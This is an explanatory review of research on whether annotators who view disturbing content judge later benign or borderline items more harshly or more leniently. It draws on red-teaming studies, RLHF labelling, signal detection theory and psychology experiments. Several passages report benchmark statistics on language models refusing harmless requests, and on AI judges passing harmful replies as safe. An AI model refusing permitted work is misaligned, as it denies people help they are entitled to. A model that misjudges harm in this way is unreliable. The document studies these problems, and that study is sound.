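# Carryover effects when annotators judge benign items after viewing disturbing content

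## How disturbing and harmless items come to share a queue

A carryover effect is a change in a person's judgment of one item caused by items they saw earlier. It can occur whenever someone judges many things in a row, such as essays or wines. In data labelling, paid workers label text, images or video, and companies use the labels to train software or to decide what stays on a website. Some of this material is violent, sexual or hateful. Workers take items from a queue, and few queues hold only disturbing material. A rater may read a plan for hurting a child and, a minute later, a question about getting rid of wasps. If reading the plan changes how the rater judges the wasp question, an unrelated item has skewed the label on a harmless one.

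AI developers want such labels in two main forms. A harmlessness label records how harmful a prompt or a model's reply is, or which of two replies is less harmful. A refusal judgment records whether a model should have declined a request. Benign items, which the labelling policy clearly allows, give raters little trouble. Borderline items lie close to the policy line, and careful raters disagree about them.

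### Moderators and red-teamers

In content moderation, users or automated systems flag posts, and a moderator decides whether each one breaks the platform's rules. According to Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, each decision takes roughly 10 to 30 seconds, and moderators sometimes make thousands in a shift, with spam in the same stream as graphic violence and sexual abuse material. How often moderators see distressing content varies widely. Of the 160 moderators they surveyed at one company, 28.7% saw content they found distressing every day and another 21.3% every week, but the most common answer was less than once a month.

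Red-teamers produce the disturbing material themselves. A red-teamer plays a malicious user, coaxes a language model into a harmful reply, documents how harmful it is, and starts again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle and the distress it can cause. It also explains that people still do this work because harm depends on context, and testers draw on their own lives and expertise to anticipate it.

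*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this work at Anthropic, an AI company, in unusual detail. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and make it behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers left the definition of "harmful" to the workers. At the end of the conversation, the worker scored the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Each task consisted of five such dialogues, typically on five different topics. Workers could finish at least two tasks an hour, so they began a new dialogue about every six minutes.

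Workers rated about 35% of their own attempts as successful, and their scores clustered at 0 and 4. Someone who had just got something vile out of the model would therefore often find only harmless replies in the next dialogue, and would have to rank those for harm too. Three reviewers later scored each of 1,000 transcripts on the same scale. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was weak, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. With agreement this low, something other than the item could have affected the labels, but carryover is only one of many possible causes.

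A related Anthropic project introduced benign material more directly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a core dataset built from 44,000 comparisons in which workers chose the more helpful of two replies and 42,000 in which red-teamers chose the more harmful. These were separate tasks on nearly the same interface, but the researchers warned red-teamers about upsetting content and frequently invited them to stop and switch to the helpfulness task. A worker who switched because something had upset them would then judge ordinary requests for help while still upset, which might distort their judgments. Roughly 20 prolific workers supplied about 80% of the data at the stage when the team vetted workers, so a shift in a few people's judgments would not simply have averaged out.

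Other teams mix queues on purpose. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of how raters' identities affect their labels, drew 30% of its comments from above a cut-off on an automated toxicity score and the rest from below it, to limit what raters had to read. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes DeepMind's early dialogue model Sparrow, combined rules about harm with rules about other matters. It suggests that the mixing was good for raters' well-being, but says this was not tested. Mixing also means that raters judge some benign items after disturbing ones.

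### What people still label

AI systems have since taken over much of this work. The change began early: in the method of *Constitutional AI* (2022), an AI model supplied the feedback on harmlessness while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. By 2026 automated judging was the norm in red-teaming research. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers and found that 51% used specialised classifiers to judge harm, 46% used general language models as judges, and 17% used human annotators. (Many papers combine methods.)

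According to Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company still uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

Human annotators also check the automated judges, often in small numbers. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) concerns AI judges whose scores serve as rewards in training. Two people labelled 200 replies for it, and one designated annotator's label was used for the 29 on which they disagreed. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators relabelled 3,000 replies, a 5% sample. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, one author labelled all 1,040 replies used as the human reference. With so few annotators, a change in one person's standard can alter the assessment of a judge that will score far more replies than any person will read.

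### What counts as carryover

A rater's labels can change over a shift for many reasons. To isolate carryover, take one rater and one item at one moment in the shift, and imagine two histories: the rater has just seen disturbing items, or has just seen neutral ones. Carryover from the disturbing items is then

carryover = P(flag | disturbing items before) − P(flag | neutral items before)

where P(flag) is the chance that the rater marks the item as harmful. A positive difference is a harsh shift, in which the rater flags more of the same items. A negative difference is a lenient shift, in which the rater flags fewer.

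Carryover is different from learning the policy. A rater who gets feedback on a mistake or rereads the guidelines will label differently afterwards, regardless of which item came just before. The two can be hard to separate, because raters also learn from examples, and someone who has read fifty requests about weapons may have become better at spotting the fifty-first. Fatigue builds up with hours worked, and a rater can tire from reading recipes as well as threats. Learning and fatigue both produce drift, which is any change in a rater's standard over time, and carryover can also cause it. If Tuesday's queue holds more abuse than Monday's, the rater will flag more on Tuesday even if their standard hasn't changed.

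Lasting differences between raters are also distinct from carryover. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts and found that those with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings. This correlation across people does not show how one item affects the rating of the next.

### Why borderline items would move first

The prompts in that study ranged from fully benign to unambiguously harmful, on a scale from 0 to 1 that the researchers set when they generated them. Raters disagreed most about prompts between 0.4 and 0.8. One prompt that split them asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. A rater could read that as a student's question or as a warning sign, and the previous ten items might influence which.

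Automated judges disagree on similar items. Wan and colleagues ran eight of them on the same 1,040 replies, all from attempts to make a model misbehave. All eight classed 918 replies as failed attacks and 10 as successful. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the human annotator counted as successes. One of these replies answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. The judges differed in their criteria, not in what they had just seen, so the result is not evidence of carryover. But it suggests that a change of standard would show up in the ratings of disputed replies like these.

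Suppose a rater flags any item that seems more harmful than some threshold. If the threshold moves slightly, only items already close to it change labels, so a clearly benign item, such as a question about pancakes, keeps its label. A small shift in how harmful clearly benign items seem might therefore appear on a 0-to-100 scale but not in yes-or-no labels. Comparisons between two replies could be even less affected, since a shift that makes both look worse by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. This is not a finding about raters in a safety queue, but it can help an experimenter decide which items to watch.

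### What a shift costs in each direction

A model trained on labels that carryover has made too harsh may learn to refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. If carryover makes labels too lenient, harmful replies enter the training data marked as acceptable or pass a safety test they should fail.

Over-refusal has almost disappeared on the older tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models on XSTest, a set of 250 hand-written prompts that are safe but resemble unsafe ones, and recorded refusal rates of 0.4% to 2.8%. The same models refused 6% to 33% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard and 15% to 45% of those in FalseReject, which are harder collections of benign prompts. These rates include only refusals that the models wrote themselves. On OR-Bench-Hard, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of prompts, and a separate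 classifier blocked another 17.4%.

Disturbing prompts seem to be less common in ordinary traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates between 2.3% and 4.3% from its developers' tests of Beam, an open-weight model, and two other models on 100,000 real user prompts. Some of those refusals may have been warranted.

Models still refuse some harmless requests and comply with some harmful ones, and reducing one error can come with an increase in the other. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of recent models and a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests. Anthropic found that the later Mythos 5.1 also rarely over-refused, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. These results don't link refusals to the queues of the people who labelled the training data.

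Counting refusals is a poor way to tell wrongly flagged benign items from missed harmful ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three biology prompts. Within a set the task stays the same and only the target changes, from a benign human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a dual-use target such as a toxin. The paper uses Youden's J, the share of harmful items caught minus the share of benign items wrongly flagged, to measure how well a model separates the risk levels. Across 19 models the refusal rate ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh by refusals yet separated the risk levels best. Claude Opus 4.7 separated them far less well than its predecessors and caught no more of the dual-use prompts.

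### Sensitivity and criterion

A rater's flag rate has the same defect. It can rise because the queue got worse, because the rater got better at spotting harm, or because the rater now flags on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory separates the last two. It treats each judgment as a noisy impression of harm that the rater compares with a cut-off. Let H be the share of harmful items that the rater flags, and F the share of benign items that the rater flags. Let z be the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations (z of 50% is 0, and z of 84% is about 1). Then

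d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between harmful and benign items in the rater's perception. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the rater needs before flagging an item. When c is zero, the cut-off is midway between the two kinds of item. A rater flags readily when c is negative and reluctantly when it is positive.

A rater who flags 84% of harmful items and 16% of benign ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0, since z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If c falls to −0.3 and d′ stays the same, rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c, or about 1.3, and z(F) = −d′/2 − c, or about −0.7. H therefore rises to about 90% and F to about 24%. Suppose the rater's queue has 1,000 items and a prevalence (the share of items that are harmful) of 10%.

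| Criterion c | H | F | Harmful items flagged, of 100 | Benign items flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 (lenient shift) | 76% | 10% | 76 | about 90 |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 84 | 144 |
| −0.3 (harsh shift) | 90% | 24% | 90 | about 220 |

After the harsh shift, the rater catches six more harmful items but wrongly flags about 75 more benign ones. Youden's J falls only from 0.68 to 0.66, so c is needed to show the change. If a rater's standard moves but they can still tell harmful items from benign ones as well as before, c should change and d′ should change little. If the rater is too tired to read closely, d′ should fall.

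A criterion of −0.3 is plausible, at least for a machine. On the uncertain replies in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful ones and flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about −0.3. The estimate is imprecise because there were only nine harmful replies, and one more miss would bring c to about −0.06. Agreement rates alone can hide a bias toward one verdict. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), an AI judge agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 replies, but 13 of its 14 errors passed a harmful reply as safe.

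The formulas assume that raters' impressions of harmful items and of benign items follow normal distributions with equal variance. They also require a correct answer for each item, but borderline items have no agreed answer. For those items, the best available measure is whether raters flag the same items more or less often depending on what they viewed beforehand.

### Three expectations and a missing experiment

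One view is that later items look milder by contrast, so a crude threat seems minor next to a beheading. The opposite view is that later items look worse, either because the rater judges a new item as more like the ones before it (assimilation) or because leftover disgust or anger affects an unrelated judgment (incidental affect). A third view is that the shift is small, and that ordinary order effects and fatigue explain most of what people might mistake for carryover.

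No published experiment appears to have measured how people label harmless prompts or replies after disturbing ones in an AI red-teaming queue. The nearest data concern well-being. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* reports that, in the rating work for Sparrow, 13 of 209 raters said the effect on their well-being was worse than that of similar tasks without harmful language. But a rater's judgment can shift even if the rater feels fine. The evidence on judgment comes from other people doing other tasks, so applying it to safety labelling requires inference.

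## The view that harmless items look milder after disturbing ones

A rater deciding whether a threat is serious has to compare it with something, and the items just before it are the easiest to use. If raters judge by contrast in this way, they should rate items more leniently after seeing disturbing material.

### The range-frequency model

The psychologist Allen Parducci gave contrast a mathematical form in 1965. As Albrecht and Spektor explain in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), his range-frequency model assumes that people judge an item partly by where it lies between the extremes they have seen and partly by how it ranks among the rest:

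J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is how severe the item seems, from 0 to 1. R is the item's place in the range, calculated as its distance from the mildest item divided by the distance between the mildest and most severe items. F is the item's rank, meaning the share of the other items that are milder, and is unrelated to the F in the signal detection formulas. The weight w, also between 0 and 1, sets how much R counts.

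If w is 0.5, an item of severity 3 has a J of 0.75 among items of severity 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, because it lies three quarters of the way up the range (R = 0.75) and three of the four other items are milder (F = 0.75). Among items of severity 0, 3, 8, 9 and 10, its J is only 0.275, because R is 0.3 and F is 0.25. A rater who flags any item with J above 0.5 would flag it in the first set but not in the second.

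A run of disturbing items can lower J by lowering the rank of every milder item, and a single extreme item can lower it by stretching the range. If the worst item in the first set had a severity of 100 instead of 4, F would still be 0.75, but R would fall to 0.03 and J to 0.39. One extreme item could therefore make a rater lenient in an otherwise mild queue for as long as the rater kept it in mind.

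The model also gives the mildest item in a set a score of 0 whatever the other items are, so a question about pancakes can't look any milder after an item about a beheading. If contrast affects harmless items at all, it should affect those that sound slightly menacing, such as a question about killing wasps.

The more severe of two replies always scores higher, but the gap between them can narrow. In the calm set, replies of severity 3 and 4 score 0.75 and 1. Among items of severity 0, 3, 4, 9 and 10, they score 0.275 and 0.45. The gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.175, so a hurried rater might pick the wrong reply more often.

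Some evidence suggests that rank matters in judgments of wrongdoing. In *Sentencing, severity, and social norms*, people's concern about their own illegal downloading depended on how they thought they ranked against others, and the amount they actually downloaded did not predict it. On average, they believed that 84% of people downloaded more than they did. However, they were comparing themselves with other people, whereas a rater compares an item with earlier ones.

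### What happens when bad items become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments on how a category changes when its clear members become rare or common. All the participants were Harvard students.

The seventh experiment is the closest to safety labelling. Acting as members of an ethics board, 84 students approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, one at a time. Several hundred people online had already rated a larger pool of proposals, and the researchers used those ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieves itching, and record their reaction when it causes itching instead.

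For half the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third throughout. For the other half, it was a third for the first 96 proposals and then fell in steps to about 4% for the last 72. Students in the second group rejected more of the ambiguous proposals at the end than at the beginning, while the first group's rejection rate for ambiguous proposals did not change.

People usually cite this result as evidence that standards become stricter when problems become rare. But the last 48 proposals also allow a comparison close to the one that defines carryover, because two groups judged the same kinds of proposal after seeing different mixes of earlier ones. Students who had recently seen many unethical proposals were more lenient about ambiguous ones than students who had seen hardly any.

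The range-frequency model roughly explains why. When the three kinds of proposal are equally common, a typical ambiguous proposal is worse than about half of the others. When unethical proposals fall to 4% and the other two kinds split the rest equally, it is worse than about 72%. The range stays the same because a few terrible proposals still appear, so with w = 0.5, J rises by about 0.11.

| Study | People analysed | Question | Prevalence | Change by the end |
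|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Is this dot blue? | 50% to 6% | More dots judged blue |
| 2 | 39 | Same, with a warning | 50% to 6% | More dots judged blue |
| 3 | 91 | Same, some with instructions or a bonus | 50% to 6% | More dots judged blue, less so with the bonus |
| 4 | 37 | Same, with a gradual or sudden drop | 50% to 6% | More dots judged blue, equally for both |
| 5 | 22 | Is this dot blue? | 6% to 50% | Fewer dots judged blue |
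| 6 | 48 | Is this person a threat? | 50% to 6% | More faces judged threatening |
| 7 | 84 | Should this study go ahead? | 33.3% to about 4% | More ambiguous proposals rejected |

In the sixth experiment, students saw 800 computer-generated faces ranging from harmless to menacing. When menacing faces became rare, students judged milder faces to be threats. When students judged dots ranging from purple to blue, their answers shifted mainly for the colours in between and hardly changed for clearly blue or clearly purple dots. This fits the expectation that judgments of borderline items would shift first.

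The researchers used the dots to test whether people could resist the shift. In Study 2 they told students that blue dots would become less common. In Study 3 they told some students to answer the same way whenever they saw the same dot again, and offered some of those a chance at a $10 bonus for consistency. The shift persisted in every group. With both instructions and the bonus, it was about 30% smaller, on the scale of the statistical model, than in the group that received neither. Instructions alone did not help, and the shift in that group was larger. A labelling team that only tells its raters to be consistent might achieve little. But nobody tried warnings, instructions or payment with the faces or the proposals, and moral judgments may respond differently.

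Study 5 is the most relevant to a rater who enters a disturbing queue, because the researchers made blue dots more common. The effect reversed, as contrast predicts, and students judged fewer dots to be blue. The researchers didn't repeat this test with faces or proposals, so there is only indirect evidence that a growing share of bad items makes people lenient about moral matters. That evidence comes from the group in Study 7 whose mix of proposals never improved.

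### Repeating the result with other people and material

Mühlbauer, in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reproduced the shift with colours in two experiments. The range-frequency model predicted the shift's size and how it developed over time, but so did a rival model in which people keep adjusting their criterion.

Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, replaced the research proposals with 240 statements about a person's behaviour and asked 138 students in Germany whether each one described part of a mental illness. When statements about clear illness became rare, students counted more of the remaining ones as illness. One borderline statement described someone who has few social contacts and tends to withdraw. The effect was small and only just significant (p = 0.02), and the researchers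 estimated that a study of this size would detect it only about 65% of the time. Still, the students read sentences and answered yes or no, which is much closer to labelling text than judging coloured dots is.

Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, gave the dots and the research proposals to 60 people aged 18 to 35 and 60 people aged 60 or over. They use single items to illustrate the size of the shift. When blue dots became rare, the share of younger adults who accepted a one-third-blue dot as blue rose from 19% to 73%. The share who rejected one questionable research proposal rose from 33% to 50%. Even half that second shift would matter if it occurred in the labels of a safety queue. Among older adults, the shift was weaker for dots and not statistically significant for proposals.

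Speed may explain part of the difference, since the older adults took about 2.4 seconds longer over each proposal. In the original experiments, the effect was also smallest for the proposals, which came about 5 seconds apart, while the dots came less than a second apart. Devine and colleagues suggest that the longer gap may weaken the influence of earlier items, or that people who answer slowly may be trying harder to be consistent. Content moderators take longer than that over each decision, and red-teamers take longer still over each dialogue. If the longer gap does weaken the effect, contrast could be much weaker in their work than in these experiments.

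### What a rater would do over a shift

If contrast is the main influence, a rater should be lenient when well into a queue of disturbing items. After moving to a calm queue later that day, the rater should still be lenient at first, because the disturbing items are still the standard of comparison, and then grow harsher as calm items replace them.

For example, suppose that a rater in the range-frequency model compares each item with the previous four, with w fixed at 0.5. The rater has just moved from a disturbing queue to one whose items have severities of 1, 2 and 4. The table shows how severe an item of severity 3 would seem at each point.

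| Calm items seen since the move | Previous four items | J for an item of severity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 9, 10, 0 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 9, 10, 0, 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 10, 0, 1, 2 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 0.75 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the rater would pass the item immediately after the move and flag it two items later. The largest jump comes last, when the most severe item drops out of the comparison and the range collapses. The choice of four items is arbitrary, and if people compare each item with the last two hundred, the same change could take most of a shift. Students in Study 4 ended up with similar standards whether the move was sudden or gradual, but the study doesn't show how many items the adjustment takes.

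On this view, a long spell in a calm queue would not restore a neutral standard either, because raters always judge items against what they have recently seen. A rater who has seen only recipes and homework questions for hours might come to see the wasp question as the worst item in the queue. Raters would be most likely to miss harm during and just after disturbing work, and most likely to wrongly flag benign items late in a calm queue. The measured size of carryover would also depend on which items the experimenter chose as neutral.

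### Crimes judged one after another

Crimes are closer to the disturbing content moderators see than dots or research proposals are, and Levari and colleagues cite two studies of contrast in judging them. Pepitone and DiNubile (1976) studied contrast in judgments of how severe a crime was and how much punishment it deserved. In *Contrast effect on the perception of the severity of a criminal offence*, Rodríguez and Blanco (2016) showed undergraduates brief descriptions of five offences, one at a time. Each description came with the offence's legal name and range of prison terms, so the students had an official measure of severity, much as raters have a labelling policy. If contrast can occur even with such a measure, a written policy may not be enough to prevent it.

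Much larger experiments suggest the opposite. In *Reluctance to Downplay*, Geiser, Silver and Small (2025) asked 1,168 Americans to judge two celebrities accused of sexual misconduct. More than 80 women had accused one of violent assault, and five women had accused the other of milder acts. People wanted to punish the man accused of milder acts more after reading about the other man, although a contrast effect should have made his conduct look less serious. On a scale from 0 to 10, his punishment averaged 4.92 when people judged his case first and 5.49 when they judged it second. Support for banning him from the entertainment industry rose from 64.2% to 70.4%.

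The pattern appeared again with invented crimes. People sentenced a knife attacker who cut the victim's hands and arms to an average of 12.3 years in prison when they judged that case first, and 15.5 years when they judged it after an attack that left stab wounds to the chest and abdomen. Order made little difference to the sentence for the less serious robbery.

People punished the worse of the two celebrities slightly more when they had judged the milder case first, which is something like contrast in the other direction. Geiser and colleagues argue that people are reluctant to express less condemnation after a severe case because it might look like excusing the lesser one. To rule out outrage left over from the first case, the researchers presented two crimes side by side and changed only the question. When asked which offender should receive more punishment, 34.8% of people said both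 should receive the same, compared with 59.9% when asked which should receive less.

This is a serious problem for the contrast view, because a rater who has just seen a disturbing item is also judging a mild case after a severe one. But differences between the tasks could reconcile these results with those for research proposals. In the punishment task, each person compared two cases of the same kind, both plainly wrong, and said how much punishment was right. The students on the imaginary ethics board sorted hundreds of unrelated proposals into two groups, which is closer to what a rater does when applying a policy to a long queue. A question about wasps also involves no wrongdoing, so a reluctance to downplay wrongdoing shouldn't affect how raters judge it. That reluctance could still matter for a borderline threat that follows a worse one, especially if raters feel that passing it would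 reflect badly on them.

### Earlier items and earlier answers

Robert Wilson, a psychologist at the University of Arizona, reanalysed the data from Levari and colleagues in 2018 and proposed a simpler mechanism. In his account, each judgment depends on the current item and on two traces of the past. Earlier items push the judgment away from themselves, which is contrast. Earlier answers pull it towards themselves, because people tend to repeat what they have just said. In the notation of a safety queue,

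P(flag) = logistic(b₀ + b₁ × current item − b₂ × past items + b₃ × past answers)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The coefficient b₀ is the rater's general readiness to flag, and the other three measure the strength of each influence. "Past items" and "past answers" are running totals in which each entry counts for less than the one after it, by a constant factor.

Wilson found that these influences operate even when the mix of items never changes. He could use people's behavior while prevalence was stable to predict how far their judgments would shift when it fell. This supports contrast, since b₂ is a contrast effect, but a rater would not need to move from a terrible queue to a calm one to show it. In a steady queue where one item in ten is abusive, the item right after an abusive one would be slightly more likely to pass.

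The two influences also work against each other. When a rater flags a death threat, the threat makes the next item look milder, but the act of flagging makes another flag more likely. The net effect depends on which influence is stronger, and contrast was stronger in the original experiments. Under the formula, someone who only views disturbing material should show more contrast than someone who labels it, because they have no flag to repeat. An experimenter could test this by having some raters only view the disturbing items and others judge them.

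When Devine and colleagues fitted the model to their own data, earlier answers in the dots task influenced older adults more, which may be why their judgments shifted less. For younger adults, the decay factor for past answers averaged 0.45, so an answer five places before the latest one counted for about 2% as much. If the influence of past items fades as quickly, contrast would disappear within a few items, and a rater who moved to a calm queue would recover in minutes. But the model didn't explain the age difference for research proposals, so its account of moral judgments is less complete.

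If Wilson is right, the term "concept change" may overstate the effect. People's idea of what counts as unethical could stay the same while their previous few answers slightly influence each new one. But one result from Mühlbauer suggests that answering habits are not the whole explanation. When people compared colours for similarity, without sorting them into categories, the mix of colours still changed how similar they looked. It is unknown whether the same is true of threats or insults.

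### Does the effect depend on the subject?

Albrecht and Spektor question whether the effect is a general feature of judgment. They point to studies of body size in which a change in the mix of bodies shifted judgments of women's bodies but not men's, and suggest that social expectations determine where the effect appears. The study of young men that they cite only partly supports this difference, because it found no shift when the frequency of thin bodies changed but did find one for muscular bodies. People may shift their standards mainly on qualities they have learned to care about, in which case raters might show contrast for some kinds of harm and not for others.

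They also say that researchers have not systematically tested what happens when a socially undesirable category becomes rare. This seems to conflict with the experiments on threatening faces and unethical proposals, which tested exactly this.

Their other evidence comes from a small neural network designed to learn from sequences. They trained it to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare halfway through. On an unbalanced test, the network recognised every item in the common category but only 61% of those in the rare one. People in the original experiments erred in the opposite direction. But the training had penalised the network for wrong answers, and favouring the common category is a good way to avoid them. The simulation shows that learning from a sequence does not automatically produce contrast, but it is much weaker evidence about whether human raters show it.

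McDonagh and Sweeny (2025) challenge this view more directly in *Biased judgments of emotion are resistant to changes in the prevalence of anger*. In three experiments, students saw faces for a tenth of a second and said whether they were angry or happy. In the first, 90 students judged 640 faces or small crowds, 75% of which were angry, and another 640, 25% of which were angry. Many of the expressions were so faint that the students were close to guessing. People generally leaned towards "angry", especially for crowds and faint expressions.

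The range-frequency model predicts that a faintly angry face should look angrier in the mostly happy set, where it ranks above about 81% of the faces, than in the mostly angry one, where it ranks above about 44% (counting ties as half). McDonagh and Sweeny found no overall effect of prevalence. In the first experiment, students who began with the mostly angry set appeared to say "angry" more readily during it, which is the opposite of contrast. The second experiment, with 91 students, varied the mix separately for crowds and single faces and showed no consistent shift. In the third, with 147 students, it made no difference whether they were told the true mix, a false one or nothing.

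The paper reports identical or nearly identical test results for sensitivity and criterion in several analyses, although the two are separate measures. It also treats the shift in the first experiment as significant based on a t value of −1.31 with 46 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a p of about 0.2. The absence of a prevalence effect and the apparent shift against contrast are therefore less secure than the number of participants suggests.

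If the null result is correct, differences in study design may explain why the findings conflict. McDonagh and Sweeny gave no feedback, but they mention an earlier study in which people who received feedback and rewards became less likely to report threat when it was rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of medical images, also notes that feedback can reverse the direction of the effect. In addition, McDonagh and Sweeny's rarer category still made up a quarter of the faces, whereas Levari and colleagues reduced theirs to about one item in twenty. Contrast may require a change in prevalence that large. If so, it would matter more for raters who move between a queue full of abuse and one with almost none than for raters whose queue stays evenly mixed over time.

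## The view that harmless items look worse after disturbing ones

A rater who moves from a queue of abusive content to a harmless one carries over a standard of comparison and perhaps also an emotion. If the rater is still disgusted, angry or afraid, a question about killing wasps might seem more sinister than it otherwise would.

This kind of leftover feeling, or incidental affect, can make a rater harsher only if the disturbing item upsets the rater, the upset outlasts the item, and the rater mistakes it for a reaction to the next item. Researchers who simulate moderation work have measured changes in mood, so the material plausibly upsets people. The dispute is mostly about whether people then misread the feeling.

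### Mistaking a mood for a reaction

The standard account of this misreading dates from 1983, when the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people use their feelings as information. In their retrospective *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore (2003) explain that people who evaluate something implicitly ask themselves how they feel about it, and the answer can include a mood they were already in. People treat whatever comes to mind as relevant, including that mood, until something gives them reason to doubt it.

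Their first experiment took place in a small, dark, soundproofed room. The researchers told some students that the room made people tense and depressed, and others that it made people elated. The students then described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail and rated their satisfaction with life in general. Sadness lowered these ratings less when students could blame the room for it, and more when they believed the room should have cheered them up. Sad memories alone can't explain this difference, since all the sad students had just recalled a sad event.

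In the second experiment, an interviewer phoned students on sunny or rainy days. Students were less satisfied with their lives on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather. In both experiments, drawing people's attention to a cause of their mood changed their answers only if they were in a bad mood, the kind of mood that disturbing material would produce.

The weather result has not held up well. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, cites an Australian survey with 90,000 observations and an American one with about a million, neither of which showed any effect of weather on life satisfaction. The original difference of 1.7 points on a 10-point scale was also implausibly large, since the gap between people who had married in the past year and people who had been widowed was only about 1.5 points. Simonsohn adds that the theory could still be right. Weather may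 have very little effect on people's moods, in which case they would have no weather-induced mood to misread.

Schwarz and Clore give no formula, but a simple one captures the idea:

perceived harm = actual harm + s × m

Here m is the strength of the leftover feeling, and s is the share of it that the rater mistakes for a reaction to the current item. Time reduces m, and s falls when the rater notices the feeling's real cause. If s × m is the same for every item, adding it affects labels just as lowering the criterion, c, by that amount would, and sensitivity, d′, doesn't change. Unlike contrast in the range-frequency model, a leftover feeling could change the rating of even an item as harmless as a question about pancakes.

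### Fear, anger and disgust

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued around 2000 that it is a mistake to treat all bad feelings alike, as the formula does, because each emotion has its own way of appraising a situation. In their appraisal-tendency framework, fear goes with uncertainty and a lack of control, so frightened people should see more risk in whatever they consider next. Anger goes with certainty, control and someone to blame, so angry people should see less risk even though they feel just as bad. Disgust goes with an urge to reject or get away from something.

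Applied to labelling, it implies that the direction of the shift depends on what raters have to judge under the policy. An angry rater might decide that a reply about picking locks is unlikely to lead to harm and still think badly of the person who wanted it. Anger could therefore make raters more lenient about likely harm but harsher about malicious intent. Fear should make them harsher about likely harm.

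*Associations of fear, anger, happiness and hope with risk judgments* (2025) is a preregistered replication of three of Lerner and Keltner's experiments, with 780 American online participants. The predicted pattern appeared for people's optimism about risks in general, about positive events and about ambiguous ones, but not for negative events, which matter most to a safety rater, or for people's willingness to take risks. The experiments also concern how fearful or angry people usually are, so they show that certain people see the world as riskier, but not that a frightening item makes the next one look risky.

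Other researchers have tried to induce particular feelings. Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* that Seidel and Prinz played people the sound of someone vomiting and found that it made them harsher only about purity violations, acts that seem to degrade the body or soul, such as incest. An irritating noise made people harsher about harm and unfairness but did not affect their judgments of purity violations. If raters reacted the same way, gore might mainly affect how they judged sexual content, and insults might mainly affect how they judged threats. But across all the studies that Landy and Goodwin could compare, disgust affected judgments of purity violations no more than judgments of other wrongs.

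Ordinary discomfort may affect judgments as much as disgust does. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. Ice water produced the most severe judgments, particularly of moderate offences, the study's closest equivalent to borderline items. In a second study, however, people with a hand in the imitation vomit recommended harsher punishment for purity violations than for other wrongs, while people with a hand in ice water did the reverse.

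### Making people disgusted before they judge

Researchers have studied disgust far more than fear or anger, and Landy and Goodwin give a good reason for this. Anger usually comes with the thought that somebody has done something wrong, so it is hard to tell whether the feeling or the thought makes people judge more harshly. Disgust can occur without that thought, for example in response to rotten food.

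In the earliest published experiment, from 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust when they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". People then read short stories about wrongdoing, half of which contained their word, and rated the stories with the word as more immoral. The second study included a story in which a student council representative chose topics for discussion and nobody did anything wrong. This is the closest thing in this literature to a benign item in a queue. People judged the representative more harshly too when his story contained their word, and the difference was larger than it was for the wrongdoers.

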